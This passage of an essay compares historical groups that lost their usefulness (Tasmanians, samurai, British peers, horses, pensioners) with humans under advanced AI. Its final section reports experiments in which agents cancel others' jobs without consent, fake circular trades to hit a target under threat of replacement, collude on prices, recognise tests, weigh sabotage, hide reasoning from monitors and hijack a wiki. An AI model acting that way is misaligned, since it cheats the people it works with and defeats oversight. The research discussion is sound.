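Most of the exiles died in poor housing far from home, mainly of influenza, pneumonia and other lung diseases. Only 47 were left when the government moved them back to the main island in 1847. But Aboriginal Tasmanians survived as a people. Assadi mentions descendants of Aboriginal women and seal hunters, and other families descend from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island. The colony's parliament granted her 300 acres, and she recorded songs in her own language before she died in 1905. In 1995 the state returned twelve sites to the Aboriginal community. About 30,000 people in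 Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census, though some claims of descent are disputed.

Britain claimed Aboriginal Tasmanians as subjects under the protection of its courts. Those courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826 but never tried a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. The colony also had convicts to do its work. Aboriginal Tasmanians made a bargain with the British, who broke it once the fighting had stopped. Tasmania is therefore less of an exception than Assadi suggests.

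### Nobles who kept their lands

Some conquerors left more property alone, even though they had shared no law with their victims. After the Spanish conquest of Mexico, Hernán Cortés gave Isabel Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor's daughter, the right to tribute and labour from the town of Tacuba. Other descendants of the emperor became Spanish counts, and Mexico paid the family pensions until 1934. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought alongside the Spanish, kept some of its land. In the interview with Filan, Assadi says the Spanish kept the royal family because it made the country easier to run. Ordinary people had far less protection, and disease, war and forced labour may have reduced the population by 80% or more within a century.

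Assadi also describes Yelü Chucai, who advised the Mongols after they invaded northern China. Some Mongols wanted to kill the farmers and turn the fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai persuaded the ruler that taxing the farmers would bring in more. The farmers survived because their work was valuable to the conquerors, a protection Assadi thinks humans could do without.

India's princes are a better test, because they lost their usefulness. When they gave up their states after 1947, India's new constitution guaranteed them pensions. That special guarantee lasted about two decades, until Parliament amended the constitution in 1971 to abolish the payments. Many former princes remained wealthy because they kept palaces and other private property.

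### What mattered most

| | Shared legal origin | Newcomers' need for local labour | Who controlled courts and force | What owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, under Mughal grants | High | Mughals and nawabs, then the Company | Many estates and princely states |
| Cherokee | Partly, through treaties | Low | Georgia and the United States | A little land in the East; new land in the West |
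| Māori | Yes, in early sales | Low | Increasingly the settlers | About 7 million of 60 million acres by 1911 |
| Tasmania | Hardly any | Low | Britain | Almost nothing |
| Central Mexico | No | High | Spain | Some noble estates and town lands |

The newcomers' need for local people explains these results better than having started under shared law does. Mexican nobles had shared no law with the Spanish, yet some kept more than the Cherokee did after decades of treaties. Foner notes that English colonists were less interested than the Spanish or French in Native labour and trade, and displaced Native people more thoroughly.

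But labour cannot be the whole explanation. In Fiji, planters brought in workers from India, but the British governed through Fijian chiefs and stopped most land sales. Indigenous Fijians still own more than four-fifths of the land. Tonga kept its own king, whose 1875 constitution banned all land sales. Banner's *Possessing the Pacific* stresses the importance of Indigenous political organisation in both places. Humans would likewise be safer if they kept control of lawmaking, or if AI systems had reason to govern through human institutions.

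Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since European diseases had weakened many of the peoples concerned. They also come from places where the newcomers won. Dutch merchants obeyed Japanese rules at Nagasaki for more than two centuries, but Japan could have expelled them at any time. The best support for Assadi would be a case in which newcomers became overwhelmingly strong, needed nothing from the original owners, and still left their property alone, but none of these cases fits.

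One difference is in his favour. The Company's directors sat in London and settlers brought English law with them, so the newcomers could replace the courts and governments they found with their own. AI systems have no home country to supply these. They would have to turn human institutions against their owners from within, as the settlers did with the Native Land Court, or build new ones that other AI systems would trust.

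## What happened to those whose work was no longer needed

India's princes lost their guaranteed pensions about two decades after they gave up governing, although many kept their palaces. Other groups have also stopped being useful while the legal system mostly stayed in place. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems gradually took over most work, but they are usually compared instead to working horses, which people owned and sold and which had no rights.

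### Working horses

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. Off farms, the number fell sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925. Chicago had perhaps 100,000 horses in 1900. By 1940 it had fewer than 2,000 horse-drawn vehicles and over 600,000 cars, according to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*.

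Farm horses lost their work slowly. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960, and many farmers kept horses alongside their tractors for years. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that by 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. But a horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland whether or not it worked. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to feed people and other livestock.

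Between 1920 and 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by just under 3% a year, which farmers could have achieved largely by breeding fewer foals. Slaughter became more important later. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed 18,700 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's fall. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to 49% of the fall, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. An owner's affection did not always protect the animals. *Machines Replaced Horses, Then People…*, a memoir in Gas Engine Magazine, describes a farmer who was heartbroken to sell his carriage horses, knowing that the buyer would resell them for pet food.

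By 1999 the number of horses in the United States had recovered to 5.3 million, nearly all of them kept for recreation. People's fondness for horses supports a fairly large population, but only about a fifth as large as the one farm work once supported.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, argue that humans differ from horses because they can own capital, vote and revolt. Humans can also decide whether to have children. These are large differences, but ownership would protect some people much more than others. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Most people today could not live on income from property, so without wages they would depend on votes, relatives or state payments.

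### Landed aristocrats

Millidge used aristocrats as a warning to human owners because they had property, legal privileges and political power when industry began to overtake farming. Britain's hereditary peers are the easiest to trace, because public records give the value of their estates at death.

| | Around 1900 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Average estate of over £20 million in today's money | Fell to about £5 million, with some recovery since the 1980s |
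| Legal privilege | Trial by fellow peers for serious crimes | Parliament abolished it in 1948 |
| Political power | The House of Lords could block almost any bill | Lost its veto over most bills in 1911; most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999 and the rest in April 2026 |

The wealth figures in the table come from The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) examines the estates of 3,074 peers. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth, but the peers' wealth held up, probably because many had already moved money into other investments. On this evidence, the decline began after the First World War. An earlier study from the same project, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates serious decline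 to the Second World War. It also finds that the wealth of newly titled businessmen had obscured the losses of older families between the wars.

The peers lost ground along with other rich people. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Over the first half of the 20th century, Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 8% to 80%. Bond and Morton think high rates encouraged peers to avoid the tax, for instance by putting money in trusts, so the records probably exaggerate their losses. In every decade the typical peer still died a millionaire in today's money.

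Hereditary peers found political power harder to keep, though they gave it up slowly and on favorable terms. According to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*, 92 of about 750 kept their seats in the House of Lords in 1999 because the government wanted to avoid an aristocrats' rebellion. The House of Lords Library reports that 85 were still sitting in March 2026, and that the government gave 29 hereditary members life peerages so that they could stay.

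This is fairly good evidence that people can keep ordinary property after losing both their usefulness and their power. But the peers held their land and shares under the same law as shopkeepers and newly rich manufacturers, who had no wish to weaken it. Many peers also worked in business or politics, so they were never as useless as humans might become.

How landowners elsewhere fared depended more on who controlled the state. In Ireland, tenants organised rent strikes and elected their own members of Parliament. From 1903 the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. In 1945 the authorities in Germany's Soviet zone took every estate of more than 100 hectares without compensation. Germany's highest court let those seizures stand in 1991, after reunification.

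Japan's samurai, hereditary warriors who lived on state stipends, lost their income by law. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that conscripted peasants with modern rifles made their skills obsolete. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds worth between 5 and 14 years' payments. Many lower-ranking samurai could not live on the interest. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. Most of the leaders who ended the stipends had been samurai, but this shared background did not protect the rest.

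The samurai and the Indian princes relied on stipends that a government could stop, while the peers owned assets, such as shares, that other people also wanted the law to protect. A basic income for people displaced by AI would be more like the stipends than the shares.

### Retired people

Hanson compares humans among robots to people retiring abroad. Most retired people in rich countries do live securely without working. The poverty rate among Americans aged 65 or over fell from more than a third in 1959 to about a tenth in recent years, largely because of public pensions.

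Votes are part of the reason retired people receive public pensions. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. But voting cannot be the whole explanation. Germany created the first national old-age pension in 1889, under a government that answered to the emperor, partly to draw workers away from socialism. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spend about as much on pensions as dictatorships with similar incomes and similar numbers of old people.

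Families are another reason, since a pension for the old also spares their children the expense of supporting them. But parents have not always trusted their children to do so. In parts of Germany, Austria and Scandinavia, farmers who handed over the farm to a son often signed a contract listing the room, grain and firewood he owed them. A court could enforce it if the son didn't provide them.

Workers also expect to grow old. Suppose each generation pays the old 10 units and expects 12 from the next generation. A human worker who is nearly certain to reach old age has good reason to keep this arrangement going. An AI system that saw a 50% chance of becoming obsolete and receiving support would expect only 6 units back for its 10. But it would still gain by leaving alone human property worth 2 units to it, if that earned it the same chance of support. So the expectation of obsolescence, which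 Assadi relies on, is a better reason to respect what humans own than to pay for their upkeep. It is a reason for neither if AI systems expect to treat each other well whatever they do to humans.

Humans have family ties to the old and expect to grow old themselves, but even this does not always protect the old. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado recorded that the Aché of Paraguay, who lived by foraging until the 1970s, sometimes killed old women who had become a burden. Rich societies can support the old with much less sacrifice, and an AI economy might be rich enough to support humans very cheaply.

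The legal right to a pension can be weak. Ephram Nestor paid into the American Social Security system for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, ruling that workers have no property right in future benefits. Private savings are not perfectly safe either. In 2010 and 2011, Hungary's government took over about $14 billion of private pension savings by threatening to take away future state pension rights from savers who refused, even though most of those savers could vote.

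Humans living beside AI would keep the legal rights that retired people have now and, at first, the right to vote. But AI systems, unlike human politicians and judges, would not have elderly parents. So the treatment of retired people is good evidence that humans will look after each other when they stop working, but much weaker evidence that AI systems would look after humans.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

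Votes protect people only while the powerful have to respect the result. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites shared power because they feared revolution. They could have offered higher wages or poor relief instead, but the poor had little reason to trust that such promises would be kept once the danger had passed.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 100 units to the poor. The rich can hand over 20 units in any year, but will do so only when they fear a revolt. If the poor expect to be dangerous in eight of the next ten years, they can expect 160 units without revolting, which is more than a revolution would bring. If they expect to be dangerous in only two, they can expect just 40. To stop them from revolting now, the rich have to give them the vote, which lets them claim 20 units every year, or 200 over the decade.

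Oddly, the theory implies that people who are always dangerous may gain fewer lasting rights than people who are dangerous only now and then. Some evidence from Russia supports this. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues, 2018) found that when the tsar created local assemblies in 1864, peasants got fewer seats in districts where there had been more unrest.

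Other evidence supports the basic claim that fear of revolution led governments to widen the vote. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied 12 European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to widen the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. Earl Grey, whose government passed Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said openly that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution.

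Fear does not explain every extension of the vote. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that many rich Britons wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then spend money on clean water and sewers instead of favours for a few supporters. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) concludes that poor men mostly won the vote through the threat of unrest, while women mostly received it from parties that hoped for their support. Competition between powerful groups can help people whom nobody fears. Humans might benefit in the same way if rival AI systems, or their owners, wanted human allies.

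Voting rights can also outlast the need that produced them. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds still vote. But young people were still useful as workers and taxpayers, and older voters had children that age.

In Louisiana, about 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896 and only 5,320 in 1900. The federal constitution still banned racial discrimination in voting, but a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests designed to exclude them, and the federal government did not intervene. White landowners still needed Black workers, but that did not protect Black men's right to vote.

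In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable because it still gives the poor power after the threat of revolt has passed. But elites in their theory may also end democracy through a coup if they stand to lose little enough from it. The European poor could always have threatened revolt again. Robot soldiers and police could permanently remove that possibility, and no country's history shows how long voting rights would last afterwards.

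### States that live on oil

Oil-rich states, which political scientists call rentier states, come closer to this situation because their governments can raise money without much help from citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. Ross suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

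Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* A country with no other industry will look dependent on oil, and whatever held back its industry may also have held back democracy. So they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make governments more authoritarian.

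Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after about 1980. In *More Oil, Less Democracy*, Kevin Tsui (2011) studied oil discoveries, which depend less on a country's politics than oil exports do. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after three decades. Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but not everywhere.

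Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It has since saved about $2 trillion in a public fund without becoming less democratic. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 despite relying heavily on diamonds. These examples suggest that institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. Many countries would likewise have democratic institutions in place before AI took over most work. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run almost everything except the oil fund, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people.

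Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest it as a model for sharing the income from robots, and note that Alaskans approved the fund by two to one. But in 2016, as oil revenue fell, the governor cut the dividend to about half the amount set by the usual formula. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

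The Gulf monarchies separate usefulness from privilege more sharply. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, but few can ever become citizens. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive secure government jobs, free health care and often land. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to live well without being useful, but the rulers have kinship ties to citizens and rely on their loyalty. Citizens also have little power to defend their position. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024, and by May 2025 his government had taken citizenship from more than 37,000 people, most of them women who had acquired it by marriage.

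### Applying the theory to AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that automation could do to advanced economies what resource wealth appears to do to some states. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI systems and recommends passing it before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. That timing makes sense, but the tax would help to create the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, one that depends on AI revenue.

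Carvalho thinks advanced countries built welfare states largely to stave off revolution, and that elites with capable AI and robots would have no reason to support a basic income. In the extreme case, they might see no reason for most people to exist. He considers this unlikely but worth attention. His argument assumes that elites act almost entirely from self-interest. Britain and America's extension of the vote to women and young people gives some reason to doubt that.

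Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and so to deal with disempowerment through politics. That seems right for the early stages, when officials and soldiers are still human. For the later stages, they assume the point in dispute, that votes would still bind governments that no longer needed voters.

Economists have also asked which payments could replace wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that the owners of computers and robots would receive a growing share of the income from a fully automated economy. They favour giving everyone a share of this capital, or a basic income funded by taxing it. Both would probably reduce inequality about equally well, but the fate of the samurai and the cut in Alaska's dividend suggest that owning the capital would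 be safer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a unique key to some computing power that only that citizen could use or lease out. People could then withhold something valuable, much as workers can go on strike. If the computers could not physically run without the keys, citizens would have some leverage even against a government that ignored its courts. But whoever guarded the data centres might replace the locks, and computers built later might not need the keys.

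### What outlasted usefulness

Ordinary property was more secure than payments from the state. British peers stayed rich for a century after farming lost its importance, although they lost their political power. State pensions have survived in many countries, but governments ended the stipends of Japan's samurai and India's princes when few other people had a stake in them.

Law helped obsolete groups when it protected them under the same rules as everyone else. Votes helped retired people, but dictatorships also pay pensions. Sympathy kept some horses alive and probably does much more for elderly parents. Force mattered most when someone wanted to change the rules, as happened to the samurai and East Germany's landowners.

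All the human groups that kept their position relied on more than the law. Even a peer who did no work had relatives in government, money to spend and, after 1999, a vote, and the people enforcing his rights were human. The horses had none of these advantages. Humans who no longer had work to offer would still have all of them at first, but the advantages would lose much of their value if AI systems took over government, policing and the courts.

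## How AI systems act under human rules today

Horses, peers and samurai lived among humans, so their histories offer little evidence about how AI systems would treat people. Researchers can observe current AI systems more directly to see whether they follow human rules when they would gain by breaking them, and how much human work they still need. Most of the evidence on whether they follow rules comes from experiments with AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own.

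### Sharing a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but have to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a food order. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios.

One setting comes fairly close to a dispute over property. Between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a list of computing jobs overnight, and all the jobs share a token budget that is too small. Tokens are the units of text AI companies charge for. In one scenario the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The software lets any agent cancel or shrink other people's jobs. On average, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did it.

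Runs with this kind of interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so taking from others benefited at least the group. The interference was closer to breaking a norm than a law, since the software allowed it. Another AI model classified which cancellations lacked consent, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgments.

The agents worked together poorly. A single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though they could message each other. In the largest Sonnet 5 teams, only a tenth of the agents did anything. Assadi doubts that large numbers of AI systems could coordinate well enough to rob humans, and for now these results support him. But part of the problem was a lack of leadership. When Paliskara and colleagues added an extra Claude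 agent to direct the others and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

Written rules had mixed effects. In one setting, agents at a clinic had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook whoever they displaced. A few firm instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking in which one person had made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. At least one agent acted against the request in 65–77% of runs, depending on the model. House rules against overriding other people's choices reduced overrides by the Claude agents but did not eliminate them.

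Some of these failures were probably due to carelessness, because the agent placing the order had often not yet seen the request. When software blocked checkout until agents had read their messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. A rule built into the software can therefore work where agents might overlook a written one, but only while humans control the software.

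### Fraud between coffee firms

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which AI agents run two farms, two roasting firms and two retailers. When the researchers told the agents only to earn as much profit as possible over 90 days, they saw no misconduct, and none of the roasters they were testing sent a message to its rival.

In a harder task, each roaster then had to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. No model had earned that much revenue without such a target. Under the instructions, profit was irrelevant and the agent could choose its method. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the firms, suggested that each roaster sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price in one run. Both could then record $30,000 of revenue, although neither had gained anything. Auditors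 watch for such circular trades in real companies.

The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated trade of this kind, for each model that ran the rival firm. In some runs the target was $8,000 of profit instead of revenue. The firms could fake profit too, because overpriced stock stayed on their books at the price they had paid. The last column shows what happened when the simulation marked leftover stock down to its market value.

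| Rival firm's model | Revenue target | Profit target, stock kept at purchase price | Profit target, stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned down the swap under the revenue target because the sales would have no economic substance. It took part in no inflated trades in the six runs where one would have helped it. A model that agreed to such trades half the time would avoid them in all six runs only once in 64 attempts, so Sonnet probably agrees less often than that. But a model that agreed a tenth of the time would still avoid them in all six runs more often than not.

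The agents stopped inflating trades when the instructions included one extra sentence that either forbade fraud or warned of an audit. They then tried to reach the target by lawful means, such as selling below cost. This is encouraging because the ban on fraud worked without any mention of an audit and despite the threat of replacement. But a human manager would hardly need to be told that fake sales are wrong, and nobody can list every such scheme in advance.

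The change in accounting rules had a less reassuring effect. Marking down the stock made the original swap unprofitable, so near the end of the run, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to the retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed. The settlers who used New Zealand's Native Land Court also did much of their damage legally. Humans who relied on the wording of the law would have to keep finding and closing such gaps faster than AI systems found new ones.

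These results partly support Grace's argument that plotters have trouble recruiting. A fake sale needs a buyer, so a single refusal prevented it. However, the other three models usually accepted when the trade was profitable, and a refusal would not stop a theft that one system could carry out alone.

### Raising prices without a word

Firms can also cooperate against their customers without discussing it. If each firm notices that price cuts lead to price wars, they may all keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would do this without being told to. The agents reached prices above the competitive level.

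*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion depended on whether the agents cared about future profits. Two patient agents running the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price, and two running a closed-source model charged 57% more. Agents that cared only about immediate profit charged less than the competitive price. Patient agents explicitly told not to collude charged 29% less than the competitive price.

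The instruction worked, but its effect was stronger than intended. Differences between the agents did not always prevent high prices. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model reasoned that pricing just below its rival would win customers and avoid "potential price wars", and both kept prices high.

High prices that arise without any agreement are often legal, so these agents weren't necessarily breaking the law. The result still matters for Grace's argument. She expects plots to fail partly because somebody reports the plotters when they ask for help, but agents don't need to ask for help if they can reach an arrangement at other people's expense just by watching each other's prices.

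### A taste for AI writing

Grace also worries that the law could stop applying at the line between humans and AI. This might start, for example, if AI systems preferred dealing with other AI systems. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Walter Laurito and colleagues warned that a preference for AI-written text could lead to discrimination against humans in general.

The version published in 2025 used 109 products, 100 abstracts of research papers and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a human and one by each of five language models. The same five models acted as buyers, choosing between a human description and an AI one, and saw each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the original counts and confirmed the main finding. On products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time. Human judges chose it 36%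 of the time, so better writing by human standards doesn't explain the models' preference.

Żatuchin also checked whether models favoured their own writing over that of other models. On average they chose it 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, but the uncertainty ran from 0.8 points less to 4.6 points more, so there may be no such effect. A preference for AI writing that all the models share is slightly worse for humans than each model favouring only its own text, because it puts humans on one side and all the AI systems on the other. If each model favoured only its own text, the models would be rivals and people would be one group among many.

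The experiment is far from showing loyalty among AI systems. The models chose between pieces of writing and were not asked whom they would rather trade with or protect. Żatuchin cites other research suggesting that language models rate text more highly when it is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, which could explain the result. Many choices also depended on the order of the descriptions. In the runs that recorded position, the models typically chose by position, whether first or second, on 40% of items, regardless of content. The models tested are also old, and include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

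A human seller could avoid the bias by asking an AI system to write the description. That would protect the seller's income but make the seller a little more dependent on AI. A job applicant who wrote their own letter might lose out to one who used AI, without anyone breaking a law.

### How much work still needs people

Human workers are still better at many jobs, but their lead is shrinking fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The test has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in all, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 held the July record, and Anthropic's *Introducing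 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

These projects come with a clear brief, which makes them easier than many jobs. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Clients are also still paying people. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours of work.

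The Remote Labor Index still needs human judges. When its developers tried using AI, the AI judges overrated the newer models, in GPT-5.5's case by almost three times. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model had flaws that only someone who opened it would notice. Salib and Goldstein's case for trade depends on courts that can tell whether both sides have delivered what they promised, which for now seems to require people.

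AI companies still rely on human engineers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up in AI research from the use of AI. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the working code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still need human input. The share of changes that engineers hand over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September.

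Two figures are too few for a forecast. The share would reach half in spring 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in early 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion.

Google's leaders have differed on how close AI is to improving itself. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in October that the company was "pretty far" from full self-improvement (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities and said that Google would keep humans overseeing the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Both may be right, since AI can speed up research a good deal before it can do the research alone.

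A person at DeepMind also checks every code change before release, but this is a company rule that managers could drop if it slowed them down too much. None of these measures covers physical work, such as making chips and repairing power lines, where AI systems will probably need people for longer.

### Why good conduct counts for little

Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to fake sales in a simulation run by people who could switch it off. The refusal is a better result than agreement would have been, but it is weak evidence of how a system would behave if nobody could switch it off, because a system that respected the law and one that obeyed only while it had to would both behave well under supervision.

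An AI system's good conduct under supervision can be weak evidence that it is sincere, and bad conduct is more informative. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sincere or merely calculating. A sincere system would pass 99% of tests, failing occasionally by mistake. A calculating one would pass 97%, because it nearly always sees that cheating would be unwise. After 20 passes in a row, the chance that the system is sincere would rise from 50% to only about 60%. One failure on the first test would have lowered it to 25%.

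The East India Company is another example. A Mughal official writing in 1680 could have reported more than sixty years of mostly lawful trading at Surat, but could not have learned from that record what the Company would do with Bengal once it had the stronger army.

AI systems may also notice that they are being tested. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's new model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, though it isn't clear how much this affects the results. In one case Argon considered sabotaging software but decided against it, reasoning that otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason for behaving well would disappear if it thought nobody was looking. Argon's written reasoning revealed its motive in this case, but it can often hide its intentions from people who monitor that reasoning,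 although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Supervision doesn't always prevent harm either. Paliskara and colleagues point to a real case from 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a public wiki. The agents were neither powerful nor independent enough to get away with it permanently, so the case is a relatively informative warning.

Researchers can still learn a good deal from tests that change one condition at a time. When Sugiura and colleagues changed how their simulation valued leftover stock, inflated trades between GPT-6 Astra agents fell from three of three runs to one of three. So the agents' honesty depended partly on what dishonesty would earn them. Researchers could vary supervision similarly, by telling agents that the audits had ended or that nobody could replace them any more. If the agents' conduct got steadily worse as these controls weakened, it would be hard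 to trust them without any controls. Unchanged conduct would be mildly reassuring, provided that the agents believed what they were told.

None of these experiments tests the claim that divides Assadi from Yudkowsky and Soares. To test it, researchers could run a long simulation in which agents and human players both own property, and then make it profitable to seize property. If Assadi is right, agents that expect better models to arrive later will leave the humans' property alone, even after the humans have stopped producing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the agents to rob the humans but not each other. A simulation could not settle how systems far more capable than today's would behave, but if today's agents already robbed only the humans, people would have reason to worry long before AI systems stopped needing them.
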